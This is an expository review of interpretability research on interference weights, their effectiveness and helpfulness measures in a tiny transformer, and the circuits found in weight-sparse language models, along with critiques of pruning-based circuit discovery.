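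In this example, the three copying weights reinforce one another, a kind of constructive interference that Olah noted. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that overlap between features can also help, though Olah thought it was always harmful. When features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that each one's overlap helps to reconstruct the others. Overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a weight is interference.

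### Two definitions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, proposed two ways to define interference. One compares a virtual weight with the ideal weight the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features, and counts the difference as interference. The other removes the weight and measures the change in the loss:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij})$$

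A useful weight has a positive $\Delta L$, because removing it increases the loss. The definitions agree for the triangle, because the ideal weight between two different features is 0, and removing a weight of −0.5 makes the output more accurate whenever both features are active. They disagree if compression shrinks a needed weight from 0.8 to 0.5. The weight then has −0.3 of interference compared with the ideal, even though the whole weight is useful by its effect on the loss.

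In their first experiment, the researchers trained two networks to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting from different random seeds. The copying weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight's value in one network did not predict its value in the other. In this task the copying weights were also larger than the interference weights, so a simple size cutoff would have separated the two.

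In a one-layer language model, however, an earlier study had found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, whose useful weights overlapped in size with what looked like interference. To reproduce this, the researchers gave a second toy network a harder task, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The matrix $A$ contains only about 200 connections, but the network has 128 × 128 = 16,384 virtual weights, and the useful and interfering ones overlapped strongly in size.

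Undoing the compression mathematically becomes difficult if the network shares weights in a nonlinear way. For example, suppose two features must each be doubled, and the network stores them in opposite directions along one line. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas the sum of the two original weights would be 4.

Measuring $\Delta L$ for every weight takes too much compute in a large model, so the researchers tested substitutes that take less: the size of the weight, ERA and TWERA (which account for how features are active together), and how often both features are active. The substitutes looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the loss they captured than by whether they found every useful weight.

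In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder toy network and objected that removing weights one at a time ignores how they act together. Their method learns a ranking by repeatedly choosing a random number of weights to keep and adjusting the ranking to lower the loss. This method and a related one based on gradients identified the useful connections much better than raw size, ERA or TWERA did. Keeping only the top weights in the learned ranking even gave a lower loss than keeping all of them. Some of the method's advantage is to be expected, because it trains on almost the same measure that the researchers used to test it.

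### 331 million virtual weights

In these toy networks, the researchers knew which connections the task required. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. They left out the usual rescaling of the residual stream so that each path through the weights is a fixed product of matrices.

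The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added a correction for its errors. They then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of units. An input is either a token or a position in the text, so there are 5,120 possible inputs.

| What the weights connect | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Inputs to next-token scores, directly | 21.0 |
| Inputs to next-token scores, through attention heads | 83.9 |
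| Inputs to features, directly | 21.0 |
| Inputs to features, through attention heads | 83.9 |
| Features to next-token scores | 16.8 |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores (QK) | 104.9 |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the table lists about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded version computes the same function, but each pair of units has its own weight, which a researcher can inspect or remove.

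Using a one-layer model also rules out one explanation for strange links. A link between two learned features may look strange because the dictionary contains the wrong features. Tokens and next-token scores need no dictionary, so a strange link between two tokens must have another explanation.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored each weight by its effect on the model's output (effectiveness) and by whether this effect improves the predictions (helpfulness).

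Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the weight. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and $p$ lists the tokens' probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight $w$ that affects only the score of token $j$, it becomes

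$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, which is 1 when the source is a token that is present. Take an invented weight of 2. On a text where the target token has a probability of 0.5, the weight contributes ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Where the target has a probability of 0.0001, the same weight contributes about 0.0002, or 2,500 times less. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible continuation when its source is present.

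Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, the same quantity as $\Delta L$ in the toy study. For a weight that affects only token $j$, the change on one prediction is

$$\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=\text{correct}}$$

where the last term counts only if $j$ is the correct token. In the example with a weight of 2 and a probability of 0.5, removing the weight would lower the probability to 12%. If $j$ is correct, the loss rises by 1.43 and the weight has helped. If $j$ is wrong, the loss falls by 0.57 and the weight has done harm. Over many such predictions, the weight is helpful if $j$ is correct more than about 28% of the time. Its effectiveness is the same either way.

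The researchers estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. For weights into features, they calculated what the feature's activation would have been without the weight. This lets the measure detect a weight that keeps a feature off, which ERA and TWERA miss. For QK weights, they used an approximation that treats repeated occurrences of a token as independent.

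Helpfulness is harder to measure because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding the average takes a lot of text. With the formula above, this takes little compute for weights that lead straight to the next-token scores. The other weights require a lot of compute, so the researchers measured random samples of them on a billion tokens.

### The token after "IN"

The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles. The word's last two tokens are "IN" and "E". When the researchers split the prediction of "E" into the contributions of three paths, none ranked "E" first. The direct path gave its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". The model predicted "E" because all three paths gave it a fairly high score.

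The direct path combines a contribution from the token "IN" with one from its position. The largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. If training could have set the weight separately, nothing would have pushed it to become large. The two tokens are linked because the model has to pass thousands of tokens through 256 dimensions.

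The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capitals. "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

Some large weights are helpful. For example, the largest weights from one feature for Chinese text lead to a Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters. Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead of size gives much the same result.

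Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones near the top. Connections improve an explanation only if one can tell which of them matter, so an isolated explanation based on the texts that activate this feature would be better than one based on its largest outgoing weights.

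### When does the newline feature activate?

One feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, which mark the end of a line. Its strongest activations all occur in blocks of code that declare one item after another. This description fits its activations well, but its direct input weights seem to contradict the description. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, the weight from the newline token is small, and several other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights.

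A token's position in the text has little net effect on the feature, although the position weights alone suggest otherwise. Position reaches the feature through both these weights and attention, and changes in the two contributions almost cancel. Across the positions in 271 pieces of text, an increase of 1 in one contribution came with a decrease of about 0.99 in the other. Their sum is roughly constant and never supplies more than about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature.

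The most effective direct weights are the one from the newline token and the negative ones from other whitespace. The attention heads add similar evidence on both newlines and other whitespace, drawn from earlier pieces of code such as "public" and ");". The negative weights raise the amount of evidence needed to activate the feature on other whitespace. So attention detects the surrounding code, and the direct weights stop the feature from activating on most of the wrong tokens. Neither the position weights nor the direct path alone would have revealed this.

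### How many weights can go

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

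The researchers then removed weights from the whole expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured its loss on new text:

| Weights kept | Number (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 |

A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. An increase of 0.011 means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on a typical prediction, and an increase of 0.070 means about 7% less. Removing the weights with the lowest effectiveness worked far better than removing the smallest ones. But when the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the predictions became much worse.

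Even the smallest model in the table has 17 times as many weights as the original. Many of the remaining weights are helpful, so a better filter could not simply discard them. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Tens of percent had an average clearly above zero, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model.

Many of the weights help very little. By the researchers' estimate, the most helpful 2.4% of weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But selecting the most helpful weights would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight. The estimate also adds up effects measured one at a time, so it can undervalue weights that can replace each other, as GPT-2's name movers and their backups can.

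### The case for a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in the basis, the set of units that the weights connect, than in the filter. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end a word raises the score of each of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Connecting the tokens individually takes a million weights, all of them helpful. Using one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word" takes only 2,001: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the units and 1,000 out of the second.

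Nobody has yet found such a basis for the whole model. Several of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and the researchers suspect that the four attention heads also combine different functions. They suggest using effectiveness and helpfulness to recognise a better basis, which should allow the vast majority of weights to be discarded. Even then, one would have to explain how tokens compete for attention and how several paths combine, as they do for the newline feature.

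Other researchers are trying to build better units. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits a trained model's weights directly into sparse factors, without training a separate dictionary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies models trained to have few nonzero weights. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) is more optimistic about existing tools, and reads circuits that hold for all inputs directly from the weights of cross-layer transcoders in image models. The "IN" and French feature examples are a reason to check such circuits against data, since a large weight between two sensible features can still be interference.

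Another obstacle is that the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have about 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues worry that large models may eventually need billions of features. Turner and colleagues expect their measures to be useful elsewhere for links that lead straight to the output, but not to scale well to the other kinds of link in the largest models. For those, researchers would need substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. They could then test the substitutes on the tiny model, where they can measure the weights more directly.

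### Can safety research ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues think the answer may decide whether anyone can analyse a whole model from its weights. If the aim is to find out what training built into a model, interference looks like noise to set aside. They lean towards this view for alignment research, which tries to make a model's behaviour fit human intentions. But they are not fully convinced, and say the assumption needs serious scrutiny.

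Interference matters more when someone chooses the input to make the model fail. An adversarial example is an input with small changes, often invisible to people, that cause a wrong answer. In ordinary data, few features are active at once, so interference stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many features together. If 50 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the target's reading.

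Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this link in toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced their superposition. The evidence from a real image classifier was less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of its more robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition, but Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in the classifier.

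Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that one can predict such attacks from how features overlap. In small networks, the changes an attack algorithm found closely matched the ones they calculated (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). As the arrangements of features in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

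Interference may be less random than it looked in the first toy experiment, where it differed between two networks. *Signal in the Noise* reports that two small language models shared some patterns of interference between unrelated features, and that interventions based on these patterns also affected other models. A weight that appears in two separately trained models is therefore not necessarily useful.

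These studies mostly concern overlap between features, and none of them shows that a particular interference weight in a large language model causes a dangerous failure. But they are a reason against discarding weights for every purpose just because those weights have little effect on ordinary text. Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over such text. A weight that changed the output by one nat on one token in ten billion would have an average effectiveness of about 10⁻¹⁰ nats. That is below the cutoff at which Turner and colleagues removed 70% of the weights, and their sample of 537 million tokens would probably not have included such a token.

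## Language models trained to have few connections

The one-layer model in the last section has far more virtual weights than it needs because it squeezes many features through few dimensions. To try to prevent this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the models from spreading a concept over many places.

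Sparse autoencoders and transcoders limit how many features are active at once, but not how many other features each one connects to. Leo Gao makes this distinction in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and argues that setting weights to zero is a simple way to ensure few connections and no interference weights. The argument holds only if the trained model's neurons and channels are themselves the right features. In practice, the researchers found that some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things.

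### Zeroing weights and pruning with masks

After every training step, the researchers kept the weights in each matrix that were largest in absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.2 and −1.1, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.1. Training still computed an update for every weight, so a weight set to zero could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. The researchers started with all the weights and usually reduced the share they kept steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

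To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or one coordinate of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes one therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

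Each node $i$ has a mask $m_i$ that keeps it or replaces its activation $x_i$ with its average $\bar{x}_i$ over the training text:

$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i \qquad\qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model's weights stay fixed while the researchers train the numbers $\tau_i$ to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

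so each node has to earn its place. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 gives training no slope to follow, so they use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The same masks apply to every prompt and every token. The search normally aims for a task loss of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The size of the circuit is the number of edges left.

### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

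In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. One sparse model does this with 12 nodes and nine edges, using the first MLP layer and head 82 of attention layer 10:

| From | To | Edges | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual channels 205 and 207 | Neurons 2790 and 863, one channel each | 2 | Which opening mark is present |
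| Both neurons | Residual channel 985 | 2 | Positive for either mark |
| Both neurons | Residual channel 460 | 2 | Positive for double, negative for single |
| Residual channel 985 | Key channel 1 of head 82 | 1 | Where the string opened |
| Residual channel 460 | Value channel 0 of head 82 | 1 | Which mark opened it |
| Value channel 0 | Residual channel 83 | 1 | Which mark should close it |

Neuron 2790 detects double marks and neuron 863 detects single ones. In the diagram by Gao and colleagues, the nine weights range in size from 0.1 to 4.0. The twelfth node is the head's query channel, which has nearly the same positive value at every token. Replacing it with a constant across the training text increased the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero increased the loss by 0.000147.

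As an invented example, suppose the query is 6, the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at the other 19 tokens, and the value at the opening mark is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The head gives the opening mark $e^6/(e^6+19)$, or about 96%, of its attention. It writes about 0.96 to channel 83 after a double mark and about −0.96 after a single one, and the output layer uses the sign to predict the matching closing mark.

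Explaining channel 985 alone would miss its purpose. It has the same sign for both marks, so "responds to opening quotation marks" is a correct description that makes it look useless for choosing between them. Its edge to the key channel shows that it serves to direct the head's attention. Channel 460 has the information about which mark to use, but without channel 985 the head could not locate the token to copy it from.

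The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following the edges, without first choosing a task.

### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a residual channel, where it represents nesting depth. A head in layer 4 uses this channel as its query and activates only when the value is high enough, which makes the model output two brackets.

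Because the circuit averages instead of counting, one can predict when it will fail. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, which correctly produces two closing brackets, while one averages 0.1 and produces one. But an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can push a flat list over the threshold, and after 40 tokens a nested list averages only 0.05. The researchers tried both tricks, and the model made the predicted mistakes. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. (Those models may average too, but long lists could also be hard for them for other reasons.)

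This circuit was harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, resembles the two heads that continue a repeated pattern. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head finds that place by matching the name.

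### Smaller circuits at a high price

At any given task loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the sparse model's performance on the task.

Some of the 16-fold difference may come from counting edges. Ten channels feeding ten neurons in a dense model form a circuit with 100 edges, but the same 20 nodes have only 20 edges if each neuron has two inputs. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing small weights from trained vision transformers left one model's circuits with 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights but more nodes on average. Removing weights after training is very different from training a model to work without them, but the result shows that fewer edges don't guarantee a simpler computation.

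Forcing more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, since each neuron then had fewer connections and there were more possible ways to arrange them. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

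Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix prevent this. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it, so they don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed it as an unsolved problem to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

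### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models might help explain dense models even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two, switching from one model to the other partway through, and rewarded the sparse model when the final predictions matched the dense model's.

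They then changed one channel of the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. Changing the channel for quotation marks from "double" to "single" sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. In a second task, changing a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction. These results show that the bridges can find directions that affect the dense model's answer, though the dense model may compute that answer with a different circuit. Two examples are also a small sample.

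It is difficult to tell whether two models have the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They found low overlap, sometimes close to random, when they compared groups of connections in a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

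### Circuits that pruning creates

Pruning can also find a circuit that does the task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small two-layer models on children's stories and largely reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense models on two language tasks. On a third task, two of the three sparse models did too, but by a smaller margin. Drori then tested whether the circuits matched what the models were doing.

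One test used a nonsensical task. After "when leo went to the woods," the correct next word was "is", and after the same phrase about Rita it was "when". The full model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, in which the model chooses "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still few enough that the circuit could be mistaken for a real finding.

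In a task that depended on a name's gender, the full model used an attention head that attended to the earlier name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head gave every token equal attention. The circuit still gave the right answer because its remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names, so the average over all tokens indicated the name's gender. But it left out how the full model found the name.

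Some nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One node was positive on male names and close to zero elsewhere in the full model, but negative on female names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Someone who labelled these nodes by running the pruned circuit would have misdescribed the full model.

The fourth test used prompts outside the set used for pruning. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right next word is "him", because it refers to the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and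 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right word when the names had the same gender.

The rescaling that contributes to self-repair also causes part of this problem. Once pruning has removed most of the nodes, the rescaling lets a few nodes that each contribute little produce a confident answer. Holding the rescaling at its normal values made the circuits much larger. It made them better at same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another, so it doesn't solve the problem.

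Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes in the circuit for choosing "he" or "she". The original team appears to have replied, praising the evidence that nodes change roles but reporting that averages had usually given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Drori's criticism is about the pruning method and doesn't settle whether sparse training is a good idea.

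The criticism is less damaging for the bracket circuit than for circuits that researchers tested only by pruning. Predictions about long lists based on the bracket circuit held in the full model, which would have been unlikely if pruning had created the circuit. For the other circuits, showing that the nodes are necessary does less to answer the criticism. In Drori's pronoun example, removing the value nodes would probably harm the full model too, but the circuit still leaves out the attention pattern. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing.

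A researcher working on parameter decomposition also replied to Drori. They had seen similar failures in that work and attributed them to removed computations whose effects cancel out. They proposed adversarial ablation, as in VPD, with the same choice of nodes for a whole batch of texts so that the adversary can't exploit random noise in each text.

### What a single weight is for

Another follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines one weight at a time to find when it matters, which avoids having to choose tasks. The researchers set the weight to zero, collected the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. The description passed if it applied to no more than half of all tokens, restoring the weight only at the tokens it applied to undid at least 75% of the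 damage from zeroing it, and restoring the weight only at the other tokens undid no more than 25%.

On fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. One weight that passed mattered only at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

Connections can add a lot to a description of a neuron's activity. One neuron responds mainly to numbers, and "numbers" would be a good explanation of it in isolation. Its connections show that this general response combines several narrower ones. The neuron has only nine nonzero input weights, and their descriptions separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

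Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most just check for a particular token. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always had higher pass rates.

### Sparse connections for existing models

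Drori also tried to get sparse connections without training a new language model. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* trains dictionaries for the attention and MLP layers of Pythia-70m, a small existing model, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. If $V_{ud}$ contains the virtual weights from an earlier dictionary $u$ to a later one $d$, and $M_{ud}$ is a learned table of zeros and ones, the later features are

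$$F_d = \sigma\Big(\sum_u (M_{ud} \odot V_{ud})\, F_u\Big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function. A zero in the mask removes a connection on every text. This differs from Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which penalise the influence of each input feature on each output feature but let the important inputs change from token to token. The mask also removes links between features that are never active together, while keeping links that inhibit, which TWERA misses.

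Masks that can remove any connection might create a new computation, just as pruning can. Training therefore also runs the dictionaries in the ordinary way on the model's real activations, and penalises the masked version when it differs from this ordinary run. The masked version still takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain where heads attend. Every feature also keeps an unrestricted connection to the model's initial token vectors.

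The early results are modest. The dictionaries reproduced the model's activations better when they had more connections, but errors accumulated from layer to layer even with no connections removed. Many features were never active. Drori examined a version with about 100 connections per feature and found that many of the features and links made sense, including a feature for capitalised words after "of". But Drori doubted that they offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary features would, and expected clear gains only below about 20 connections per feature. Narrow features make this target harder to reach, because a later feature might need separate links from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" if the dictionary has no single feature for animals.

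Another option is to rewrite the weights of an existing model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* replaces each matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model the researchers had trained to be sparse from the start. The rewritten model needed 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from the start.

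The two models had circuits of similar size and quality for completing year ranges and choosing pronouns. Removing the sparsely trained model's circuits for picking a name and filling in Python documentation had almost no effect or even improved performance, while removing the rewritten model's circuits reduced performance as expected. This is only a limited warning about sparse training, because the researchers had switched off the original method's limit on active neurons. The models were also less sparse, with about 68% of their weights at zero, compared with as many as 99.9% in the models that Gao and colleagues trained.
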